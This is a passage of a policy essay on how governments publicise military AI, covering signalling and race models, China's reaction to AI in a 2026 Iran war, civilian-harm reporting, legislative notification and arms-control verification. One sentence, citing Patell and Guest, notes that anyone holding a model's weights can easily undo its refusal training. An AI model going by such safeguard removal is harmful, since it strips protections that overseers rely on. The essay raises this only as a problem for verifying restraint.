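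A statement alone won't change the rival's estimate if the rival thinks a state without the software would be just as likely to make it. Suppose that before the announcement the rival saw a 10 percent chance that the software existed. For that estimate to pass one-sixth, the rival must think a state with the software is more than 1.8 times as likely to make the announcement as a state without it. For it to pass 50 percent, that ratio must exceed 9. A ratio of 1.8 is not hard to reach, though, and a statement from an official who seems to have a reputation to lose might reach it.

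The result also depends on the costs. If over-preparing costs 10 instead of 2, the threshold rises to one-half, and a weak boast no longer triggers spending. The threshold also rises if preparation works badly. With over-preparing back at 2, the cost of 10 for ignoring a true claim could be a loss of 12 minus the 2 the rival would have spent on decoys. If the decoys would prevent only half of that loss, ignoring a true claim costs the rival 4, and the threshold is one-third.

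A rival has less reason to hurry if it can wait a year, learn more and still prepare in time, which is more likely with software than with ships. A rival that faces many doubtful claims may not be able to afford a precaution against each one. If a rival was already preparing, as China may have been, the announcement does not add to its preparations.

If an empty boast leads the rival to buy sensors and software, the boasting state's planners face a real buildup. They can observe some of the purchases, which are better evidence than a speech, so they have good reason to respond.

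### What race models say about knowing your rival

Game theorists have also studied whether competitors become more reckless when they know each other's strength. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, its AI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team hates losing, and at 1, a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

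Teams that know only their own skill take risks when they are weak. When everyone's skill is public, the leader looks at its lead over the runner-up, and its care equals that lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A narrow lead therefore makes for a careless winner. For two teams, the paper's strategies imply these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | All skill is public |
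|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, skill between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, skill between 0 and 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The paper's main finding about information is that more knowledge increases the danger between bitter rivals. But it notes that when rivalry is milder and skill counts for less, teams are safer knowing each other's strength than knowing only their own.

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a lead only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A half-point lead wins 62 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 95 percent of the time when it is 6. When scores are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close cut corners on safety. Public scores are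 safer than private ones unless small leads settle the race, which in the case the paper plots means a decisiveness above about 6.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, also finds that a state that is behind sometimes holds back. If the state is not very capable, or its competitor is only moderately hostile, it does not use the risky technology until it has caught up.

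A small lead in targeting software is probably not very decisive, because software spreads quickly and a slightly better program rarely wins a war. If so, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model supports openness. But states act on how decisive they believe the race is. When President Putin says that the leader in AI will rule the world, or the Pentagon promises "undisputed" superiority, they describe a contest in which a small lead decides everything. A rival that believes this has more reason to cut corners when it learns that the race is close.

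Neither model exactly fits a government's boast about its AI, because public information in the models is true and known to everyone, while a boast may be false and outsiders can't check it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety. The models also deal with how careful states are, and include little about how much they spend. The disaster in them harms every state, so they fit a badly tested nuclear warning system better than a program that sorts drone footage.

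### A missile boast that backfired

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to persuade Washington that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first in 1958 and sped up production. In 1961 it learned that the Soviets had only 4, compared with its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

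This looks like the worked example on a larger scale, because a claim that the Soviets could not back up left them facing a much larger arsenal. But there was other alarming news in the same month, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which anyone could track across the sky. President Eisenhower had given his own satellite program low priority and now hurried it along, and the first American satellite flew four months later. Nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the boast from that of Sputnik.

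Soviet missile numbers also can't fully explain the American build-up. Most of the American missiles came after 1961, when Washington knew how few the Soviets had, so other forces must have sustained the build-up even if fear started it.

### How China reacted to AI in the Iran war

The first Chinese response to the use of AI against Iran was diplomatic. On March 11, 2026, the day of Admiral Cooper's video, defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions risked "technological runaway." According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), he said the world of *The Terminator* could one day become reality. He also opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance."

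Jiang was probably responding to press reports and the Pentagon's open dispute with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, rather than to Cooper's video. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) records that he was asked about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and had used AI extensively in Venezuela and Iran. The story appeared at 6:18 p.m. in Beijing, which was 6:18 a.m. in Washington. AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) also places the warning in the context of the Anthropic dispute. China gave up nothing by responding, and the response let Beijing present the United States as reckless.

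PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), drew a different lesson. An April 23 commentary called the war a "turning point," according to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*. It said the campaign was the first to use AI in the whole cycle of operations, from analyzing intelligence to assessing strikes, and that this had "practically demonstrated and validated" the technology's value. The commentary urged the PLA to adopt AI faster and called for "anti-AI" methods to disrupt an opponent's kill chain.

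The words "demonstrated and validated" suggest a reaction to the fighting rather than to what officials said about it. But observers could not tell from the strikes alone how much AI had contributed, so the idea that it was used throughout the cycle must have come largely from American officials, companies and journalists, directly or by inference.

Claims also grew as foreign media repeated them. *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争*, from the Sichuan news site Chuanguan News, said that large AI models had been used throughout the American combat system for the first time in history. Cooper had said only that AI tools helped his staff sift data and his leaders decide faster.

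In Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026), Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer who studies China, reviews articles by Chinese military researchers. Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology discussed Maven by name and described the use of AI throughout the attack process, including to choose targets and plan routes. Kuang Lasheng, of the Academy of Military Science, was less impressed by the software. He credited years of spying, technical collection and rehearsal with supplying the data that made fast targeting possible, and he warned that good algorithms achieve little with outdated information. His account suggests that responding to American AI requires better prewar intelligence as much as better software.

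Others looked for ways to break the system. A think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security focused particularly on attacks on commercial data centers, because armies that rely on AI need them to run it. If China's military acted on that idea, American publicity about AI would have helped make a civilian industry a target.

Graham finds no proof that the PLA has turned any of this into doctrine, force structure or procurement. The researchers mostly treated the war as confirming ideas they already held, and some of the relevant studies predate it.

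### Publicity or the capability itself?

Chinese institutions follow what Americans publish. In late April CISS's *海外信息专报* (2026), a Tsinghua University digest of foreign publications, summarized an article by three US Army officers within a week of its publication. The officers had tested AI as a staff assistant and found that a brigade could produce its orders in about 23 hours. The digest also included their warnings about factual errors and about using the tools against a capable enemy. So an American disclosure can reach Chinese readers with its caveats intact.

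Yet Chinese officers expect to learn more from combat. On November 3, 2026, Yuan Yi and two coauthors argued in PLA Daily that real, detailed data about an opponent is scarce in peacetime, but that fighting soon reveals how its equipment performs and which tactics it held in reserve. They want systems that learn from this data during a war and update their software within minutes. The article, carried by China Military Online as *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争* ("how to learn war from war in the intelligent age"), is about operations, and its argument does not involve American press statements.

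The effect of announcements is easier to isolate in earlier cases, when rivals had less combat to observe. The Third Offset strategy is the best case because the Pentagon publicized it years before it had much to show. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, concluded in 2016 that Chinese defense policymakers were "clearly aware of and reacting to" it, but called for a closer study of authoritative publications. Even setting aside AlphaGo's influence, writings from the time don't prove that the announcement raised any budget.

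Replicator, the American plan to field thousands of cheap drones, is weaker evidence that announcements feed an arms race. In *Is US replicating what China's been doing for a decade*, Lau reports that analysts said the plan resembled what China had been doing for the past decade. The Pentagon justified the program by pointing to China's advantage in mass, so the United States was at least partly reacting to China.

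The PLA publishes many of its requests for proposals, which allows a better test of whether announcements matter. Researchers could count the notices for a capability that an American official has just announced and compare them with notices for similar capabilities that no official mentioned. If announcements do matter, notices for the announced capability should rise faster over the next year or two. The test would miss secret purchases, and a rise might instead reflect a real technical advance that coincided with the announcement.

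### Programs with their own momentum

China had strong reasons to buy military AI without any American announcement. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) write in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that "intelligentization," the integration of AI into the armed forces, is a top priority for President Xi Jinping. The PLA considers it essential to its most ambitious goal of matching or exceeding American military capabilities by the middle of the century. CSET examined thousands of PLA procurement requests from 2023 and 2024, many of them for AI that supports command, surveillance and targeting. Cooper's 2026 statements came too late to have caused those requests.

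The Strategy Bridge's *From the Third U.S. Offset to China's First Offset* contrasts China's long-term investment in new technologies, which its top leaders have repeatedly reaffirmed, with an American initiative whose future depended on the next administration. In late July 2026, Xi again told the military to make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies," according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026). He reportedly gave sovereignty, security and development as his reasons, and did not cite an American statement in the quoted remarks.

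The growth of Chinese writing about AI also began well before the Iran war. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles and found that the number about AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, while the number asserting that a human commander keeps final authority rose from 45 to 153. Lim counted keywords in a newspaper that prints only what the military authorizes, so the figures measure official emphasis rather than belief. Some American influence is still possible, since Maven and Replicator were in the news during the same period.

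Lim attributes China's enthusiasm for military AI to domestic politics. Xi has removed five of the six men he appointed to China's top military commission in 2022, including the last two with substantial operational experience. Lim thinks the purges reflect Xi's distrust of human commanders, and that the enthusiasm for AI reflects a hope that machines can compensate. This is an inference about Xi's thinking, but it would explain why the program continues whatever Washington says.

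Foreign threats still serve a purpose at home. After the Iran war began, a PLA media outlet posted "five lessons," including the dangers of superior firepower, the "enemy within" and "blind faith" in peace. Orville Schell, of the Asia Society, told The Cipher Brief that he thought the objective was "to alarm internally." An American announcement could likewise help officials argue for a program they already wanted.

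How much announcements matter depends partly on what a rival would do without them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the standard argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so no announcement could make things worse. The paper rejects that premise and argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. China's record partly fits both views. Its program clearly had its own momentum, but its military writers also use American examples to call for more speed.

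### When disclosure calms

Secrecy can also frighten a rival into building weapons. Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take up atomic research, but later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. More information about the German program might have slowed the American one, though by then the United States was at war and had other reasons to continue.

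Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their example of open information that discourages a race. States such as Argentina and Brazil know they are far behind the nuclear powers, and they accept limits in exchange for civilian technology. In South Africa's case, secrecy prevented a race that publicity might have set off. The country secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, but no rival raced to match it because none knew how far behind it was.

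The United States and China are close in AI, which by this logic makes disclosure riskier. But according to *150 Days of Iran War* (2026), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, Chinese analysts believe the war exposed weaknesses in American capabilities and alliances, and Beijing may now feel confident enough to take a firmer line. A less frightened rival may spend less on defense against American AI, but it may also be harder to deter.

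### Provoking a rival into waste

A government might welcome a rival's overreaction. Mahnken includes this among the uses of selective disclosure, which can lead competitors to spend money countering a capability they only partly understand. In the worked example, if the announcing state's claim is false and the rival wastes 2 on decoys, the announcing state loses nothing.

According to *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, some Chinese analysts described the Third Offset as a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, or as a hoax to hide American weakness, while others took it for a real attempt to gain technological superiority. Suspicion is only a partial defense, because a planner who thinks a claim is 80 percent likely to be a hoax would still prepare if the costs were those in the example.

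Provoking a rival into wasteful spending fails if the rival buys something useful. Suppose the announcing state gains 1 unit of benefit from the rival's waste, but there is a one-in-four chance that the spending produces a weapon that would do the announcing state 6 units of harm. The expected harm is 1.5, which exceeds the benefit. Khrushchev's boast backfired in this way, and the Soviet Union ended up facing more than 1,000 American missiles.

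Exaggerating military AI is a poor way to trick a rival into wasting resources, because the drones, data centers and trained engineers it might acquire in response are useful against almost any opponent. Decoys built to fool one particular sensor, by contrast, are worthless if the sensor doesn't exist. If an exaggerated claim about American targeting software led China to buy more drones, American sailors would have to face those drones even if the software never worked.

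## From publicity to transparency and confidence-building

Governments that advertise military AI mostly ask people to trust their claims. Transparency means disclosing information that outsiders can check. It could help a legislator find out how a strike went wrong, or persuade a rival that it has less to fear than it thinks. Officials seldom say whether they are offering transparency or only publicity, so the practical way to tell is to look at what a statement would let outsiders check.

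### Five questions for an announcement

Transparency about military AI mostly means answering five questions: which system the official means, what task it performs, how often it is wrong, who reviews its output, and what the military does after a strike harms civilians. The table lists the answers from Schuyler Moore's interview about American strikes in Iraq and Syria, the Israeli military's statement on its data tools, and Admiral Cooper's video.

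| | Moore, Centcom, February 2024 | IDF, June 2024 | Cooper, Centcom, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Project Maven's algorithms | Habsora and Lavender | No name |
| Task | Narrowing down the targets of more than 85 strikes on one date | Suggesting objects to research, cross-referencing intelligence | Sifting data, speeding up decisions |
| Error rate | None, but she said a recommendation tool often did worse than people | None | None |
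| Reviewer | "A human," after each step | An analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander | "Humans" |
| After harm | Centcom later could not say whether AI had a part in a civilian's death that month | The IDF said the tools reduce harm, without figures | Centcom declined that day to discuss the bombed school in Minab |

Moore's interview is the easiest to check because she tied AI to strikes on a particular date. This let Airwars later ask about the one that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and Centcom admitted that it could not trace its use of AI to particular strikes.

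An inquiry with access to the records could check the three jobs in the Israeli statement against the officers' accounts of 20-second approvals. Cooper's promise is much harder to disprove, because someone would have to find a strike that no person approved, and his critics do not claim there was one.

None of the three statements includes an error rate. A single figure like Lieutenant General Sahni's 94 percent would not be enough, because outsiders would also need to know what counted as an error, who picked the cases and what conditions the software worked in. Some of those details could help an enemy, so a government could publish one overall rate and let an auditor with a security clearance see the rest.

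A statement that answers all five questions can still be false. But lying becomes slightly riskier as officials give more detail, because someone is more likely to catch the lie.

### What the Pentagon reports when civilians die

Section 1057 of a 2018 U.S. defense law already requires the Pentagon to report regularly to Congress and the public on civilian harm, including data, its assessments and the steps it took to reduce harm, according to The Intercept (2026). Few other militaries publish anything similar. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) calls this reporting a positive example, but adds that past reports came late, contained errors and often drew accusations of undercounting.

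In August 2026, the Department of War acknowledged that American forces had killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, all in three air strikes in Yemen in April (*Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, 2026). Eighty of the deaths were at the port of Ras Isa and 68 were near Saada, where the bombs hit a migrant detention center, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

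The document doesn't mention AI, Maven or any other targeting software. Centcom said in 2024 that Maven had helped to find rocket launchers in Yemen, so it is reasonable to ask whether the software played a part in the 2025 strikes. There is no public evidence that it did, and readers can't tell from the document.

The Pentagon also left out why the civilians died. For each strike it gives the date, the place, the number of casualties and the kinds of evidence it used, but not how planners chose the target or what they expected to happen there. The Pentagon may well know the causes, since its December 2023 instruction lists documenting the causes of harm among the purposes of these assessments. If an outdated database entry or a mistaken label from a vision model contributed to a strike, the files ought to contain some trace of it.

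Even these limited figures let outsiders do some checking. The report's table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured near Saada, but the text below it reverses the two numbers. The totals match the table, so the mistake is probably in the text. Airwars could also compare the figures with its own count of at least 224 civilians killed in at least 30 incidents during the seven-week campaign. The Pentagon had accepted three incidents and was still assessing 15 others.

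The Pentagon's assessors ask whether American forces more likely than not caused the harm, and no one directly involved in the strike can serve as an assessor. In the three Yemen cases, they interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites because the area was contested. They relied on intelligence, images and public sources.

The Pentagon's reporting would have two other limits even if it began to cover AI. It counts only harm from weapons that Americans operated, so if an ally used American software to find a target and then bombed it, the deaths would not appear. The process can also be extremely slow. The August report adds eight civilians killed in a raid in Iraq in January 2018.

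The Iran campaign, where officials have said the most about AI, falls into next year's report and will bring a much larger workload. Airwars logged about 30 incidents for roughly 1,000 strikes in Yemen. At that rate, 13,500 strikes on Iran would produce about 400, though the two campaigns hit different kinds of targets. An official told The Intercept that the 15 unresolved Yemen cases did not "bode well" for the war in Iran. The permanent staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had fallen from 40 to nine by the end of fiscal 2025, according to Thairath Online.

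U.S. Africa Command also publishes a quarterly report. In August 2025 it announced that in the first quarter of that year it had received no new reports of civilian harm, closed one assessment and carried over one open case (U.S. Africa Command, 2025). DeCamp's statement that the command stopped sharing assessments of harm in Somalia that year therefore needs some qualification. But a count that relies on people reporting harm will miss strikes in places where nobody can report it.

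Adding AI to the annual report would be cheap. The Pentagon estimates that it spent about $2,450 preparing the whole report, and the table already has a column for the type of operation. Another column could record whether software had suggested the target, though commands would first have to log the use of AI strike by strike. Readers would also need the total number of strikes with and without AI to compare how often each kind caused harm.

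### Does publicity lead to scrutiny or replace it?

One argument for publicity is that it creates a record. Once an official has promised that people make the decisions, legislators and journalists can hold the government to that promise. Moore's interview is the best evidence for this, since without it Airwars would have had much less to ask about. Official figures are useful in the same way. Within days of receiving the civilian-harm report, Senator Jack Reed cited its numbers for Yemen alongside the deaths in Minab, according to his office's *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*.

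The opposing argument is that publicity replaces scrutiny. American officials have praised AI in videos, interviews and conference talks, but the Pentagon left it out of its only regular public report on people American forces killed by mistake. Most Americans want a human to make the final decision, so hearing that one does may satisfy them, even though they have learned nothing about how carefully that person decides. Publicity can also reward boasting. Cooper faced no consequences for a large, vague claim, while Moore's precise one led to a question her command could not answer. An official who noticed this would have a reason to be vague, though there is no evidence that Cooper's staff reasoned this way.

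The second argument is stronger on the American record so far. Publicity has created a useful record only when someone included a date, a number or an admission of weakness, and the most senior official to speak included none of these about AI. Silence would be no better, because it would protect the same secrets and give critics even less to work with. A promise in a speech becomes more useful when somebody can demand the details behind it, as legislatures sometimes can and journalists seldom can.

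### Notifying legislators

Legislators with security clearances can learn things a government can't tell the public. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, October 2026) proposes requiring governments to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorizing certain autonomous cyber operations. The requirement would cover offensive systems that can start attacks on computer networks without a person approving each attack, and that might affect civilian infrastructure. Because the 72 hours begin at authorization, the committee could be notified before or after an attack.

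The government would have to confirm that it had identified who deployed and commanded the system and had weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. It would also describe the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, but it would not have to hand over the classified evidence. The committee would then publish a redacted summary.

American law already treats some operations this way. The Pentagon must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, mainly raids and strikes meant to kill or capture particular people. For offensive cyber operations, it only has to brief Congress every three months, so a single autonomous attack would be easy to miss among the others.

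A written notice is easy to fake, so Malik and colleagues would also let the committee hold a closed session to question the staff who reviewed the operation. If the staff had done no real review, they would struggle to keep a false story consistent with one another under follow-up questions. This applies costly signaling to oversight. But legislators dislike oversight work because it takes time and wins few votes. Malik and colleagues also concede that they know of no direct test of whether their proposal would succeed.

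They then looked at whether six existing committees, in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, could receive such a notice. They concluded that at most one could, and that the obstacle was often the same law that gives a committee access to secrets. Australia's law excludes particular operations from its committee's work. Britain's committee can examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over, so the prime minister can block scrutiny of the government. The American intelligence committees qualify, but only for covert action, which leaves out most cyber operations run by the military. Malik and colleagues rated the laws and, as a check, had a language model rate them in three separate runs. One committee also qualified in each run, although the model's ratings exactly matched theirs only 53 percent of the time.

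They also admit to a serious loophole. The duty begins when the government determines that it has established who was responsible for commanding the system, so an executive that wanted to avoid notifying anyone could never make that finding. They would close the loophole by attaching the duty to the authorization of the operation, so that no later finding is necessary. They would also borrow from Canada, where a minister can postpone a committee's review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons and let the review go ahead when the operation ends.

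That would close one loophole, but somebody in the executive would still have to decide that a system counts as autonomous. If a government has an officer click to approve each attack, it could argue that the duty does not apply, however little the officer knew. Its assurance that humans make the decisions would then work as a legal exemption. For the same reason, the proposal would not cover Maven, Habsora or the other decision-support systems that make up most of what governments have advertised. To learn about those, a legislature could require notice whenever software suggested a target, and judge for itself how meaningful the human review was.

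### Confidence-building between rivals

Rival governments can't attend each other's closed legislative sessions, so they usually rely on confidence-building measures. These are agreed or unilateral steps, such as notification or data exchange, meant to reduce mistrust and miscalculation. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1972 on rules to keep their ships and aircraft from provoking each other at sea. In 1975, the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and most European countries agreed in Helsinki to announce large military exercises in advance. These measures were easier to accept because they didn't limit anyone's weapons.

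Notification could work similarly for autonomous weapons. A navy might announce that for ten days its drones in a certain area of sea will be allowed to fire on their own at anything that attacks them. Neighbors could keep their ships away and would be less likely to mistake the exercise for an invasion. They could also watch from a distance to see whether the drones stayed in that area. Notice of a software update is much less useful because outsiders can't see whether the update happened or what it changed.

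Governments can use a hotline to explain accidents. If an uncrewed aircraft fired on a foreign patrol boat because its software mistook the boat for a missile launcher, the government that owned the aircraft could call to say it had malfunctioned. The call might work even though it is only talk, since neither government wants an accidental war. But an aggressor would say the same thing. The caller would be more believable if it also grounded every aircraft of that type, which a state planning a second attack would be reluctant to do. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement.

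The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group's paper from December 2025, recommends international standards for testing military AI. Rivals share an interest in such standards because a badly tested weapon on either side could start a fight neither wanted. In models of technology races, states may cut corners on safety when the race is close. A shared standard could reduce that pressure if each side believed the other was following it. The study group also thinks a state that made its own AI easier to explain might seem to be accepting a disadvantage, so the group would put explainability requirements in binding agreements among several states.

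The idea with the widest appeal is that people should control nuclear launches. A General Assembly resolution adopted in December 2025 asks states to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures on the subject. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*, which supports the resolution, notes that its wording does not necessarily rule out AI in nuclear command systems. A president could still make the launch decision while relying on software to judge whether radar signals are missiles, with only minutes to question the result. Other decision-support systems raise the same problem, but far more is at stake here. States may also have a reason to remain vague, since the British experiments on automated nuclear threats found that such threats can be more frightening.

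### How much openness is too much

Rivals would gain more from these measures if they could check each other's compliance, but this is difficult. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both be better off buying fewer weapons while keeping the same balance between them, yet states seldom manage it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a deal needs enough openness for each side to be confident that the other is complying, but the same openness can show a rival what to attack. They find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

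The argument fits in one line. Let c be the least openness that would expose cheating in time, and s the most openness a state can allow before a rival could exploit what it learns. A deal is possible only if, for both sides,

c ≤ s

An inspector could verify a limit on the number of large drones at known airfields by counting them. A state might safely allow this, since a rival's satellites can see the airfields anyway, so an agreement is possible. A promise that a person approves every strike is harder to verify, because an inspector would need the approval records and probably the software. Those records would reveal which sensors found the targets and how quickly the army reacts, so a state might allow much less access than the inspector needs.

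Software also raises c in other ways. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about very powerful AI, splits the problem into two claims. A rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't do the forbidden thing, and that no other systems exist. Proving the second claim might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. The first can become false soon after an inspection, because anyone with access to the numbers that make up a model can easily undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

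During the Cold War, even bitter rivals could agree to some treaties because they could count each other's missile silos by satellite without exposing too much else. For AI, the promising agreements also cover things that outsiders can count or watch, such as drones, exercises and test ranges. Governments can also share strike records more safely years after a war ends, because the records then reveal less about the software in use today.

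The trade-off between transparency and security is much weaker for domestic oversight. Legislators with clearances would not use what they learn to plan an attack, so secrecy is a better reason for refusing foreign inspectors than for refusing a legislative committee. Sharing information with a committee still carries some risk, because each additional reader could leak it, as John Walker leaked secrets from inside the US Navy. But a yearly count of AI-assisted strikes that harmed civilians would give an enemy almost no useful information.

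### Where the talks stand in December 2026

Governments have opened several forums on military AI. None of them has yet produced a way to check what states say they do.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. The declaration is non-binding and sets out principles such as rigorous testing, proper training and transparency. According to the Belfer Center, 58 countries had endorsed it as of November 2024. China and Russia were not among them. Endorsing states also agreed to release appropriate information about how they follow the principles, but each decides what is appropriate.

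The declaration first appeared in The Hague at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action." At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Reuters.

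American policy changed in the same direction at the United Nations. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Washington backed a resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against the next one a year later. According to the United Nations, the full General Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution that December by 167 votes to 5, and the resolution on nuclear command by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Such resolutions do not bind states, but the one on military AI led to three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes this as the first such gathering under UN auspices. In October, 163 states backed a new resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

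The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was easy to make because neither government had said it wanted AI to control that decision, and neither offered a way to verify it. No published agreement between them extends the commitment to targeting software. A year after the Lima meeting, under President Trump, the United States voted against the UN General Assembly's resolution on the same subject.

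The slowest forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At the end of 2025, according to the Belfer Center, 129 countries favored binding rules on them and 12 opposed such rules, including the United States, Russia, India and Britain. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. In September 2026 an expert group agreed on a text, though Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to AFP (2026).

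The convention's review conference in November was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, as Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the final night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and the text no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

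States therefore have until 2028 to develop an instrument whose legal status they have not settled. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold, whose organization campaigns for a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia. He writes that both had weakened earlier drafts, but he describes only Russian objections in the last hours.

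A government that promises human control in its speeches but resists writing it into law may still be sincere. The trade-off between openness and security suggests that a state that keeps its promises may refuse a treaty if it expects rivals to cheat and sees no safe way to catch them. Outsiders can't tell from the refusal alone whether a state is insincere or worried about cheating. But without the treaty, the state could break its promise without violating any new rule, so the promise alone is weak evidence of what it will do.

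Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out the decision-support systems that make up most of what governments publicize. The General Assembly's work on military AI is broad enough to include them, but so far it consists of resolutions and discussion.

### When reassurance alarms a rival

A government can also act alone by limiting itself in ways that a rival can see. Patell and Guest consider an extreme case in which the United States is about to develop AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other states. A frightened rival might attack before the AI was developed. To prevent this, the United States could try to show in advance that it would not use the AI to destroy a rival.

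Signals of this kind are harder to make convincing than ordinary threats. Patell and Guest argue that spending money to prove good intentions does not work, because an aggressive state would gladly spend as much to avoid being attacked until it was strong enough. Public promises are also weak, because a state with overwhelming power might not care about its reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy. Leaders also change, so one president's sincere promise may mean little under the next. Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. For example, it could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and risk their destruction if it attacked. They acknowledge that no government is close to accepting such an arrangement.

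Some of Patell and Guest's more modest proposals could make a rival more nervous. The Pentagon protects its most secret weapons in Special Access Programs, and in some cases tells only a few members of Congress about them. Washington could end this limited disclosure for weapons developed with AI and declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. But a rival might wonder why the Pentagon suddenly needed these rules. Patell and Guest see the same risk in revising the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, since other governments could take a revision as a sign that new capabilities were coming and speed up their own programs. They still expect the benefits to outweigh the risk, because a new rule is only weak evidence of an overwhelming advantage.

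Announcing a rule on the use of an AI weapon can calm a rival or alarm it, because the announcement may also make the weapon seem more likely to exist. Suppose the rival's fear depends on p, the chance that the weapon exists, multiplied by u, the chance that its owner would use it aggressively. Before the announcement, the rival puts p at 10 percent and u at 50 percent, so the product is 5 percent. The announcement raises p to 15 percent. If it also lowers u to 20 percent, the product falls to 3 percent and the rival is calmer. If it lowers u only to 40 percent, the product rises to 6 percent and the rival is more afraid. Because p rises by half, u has to fall by more than a third for the announcement to reassure the rival.

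This favors starting with systems that rivals already know about. Maven is already public, so if Washington published its rules for reviewing Maven's suggestions, p would hardly move, and any effect on u would be a gain. A pledge about a weapon rivals had never heard of would have to be much more convincing to do any good.
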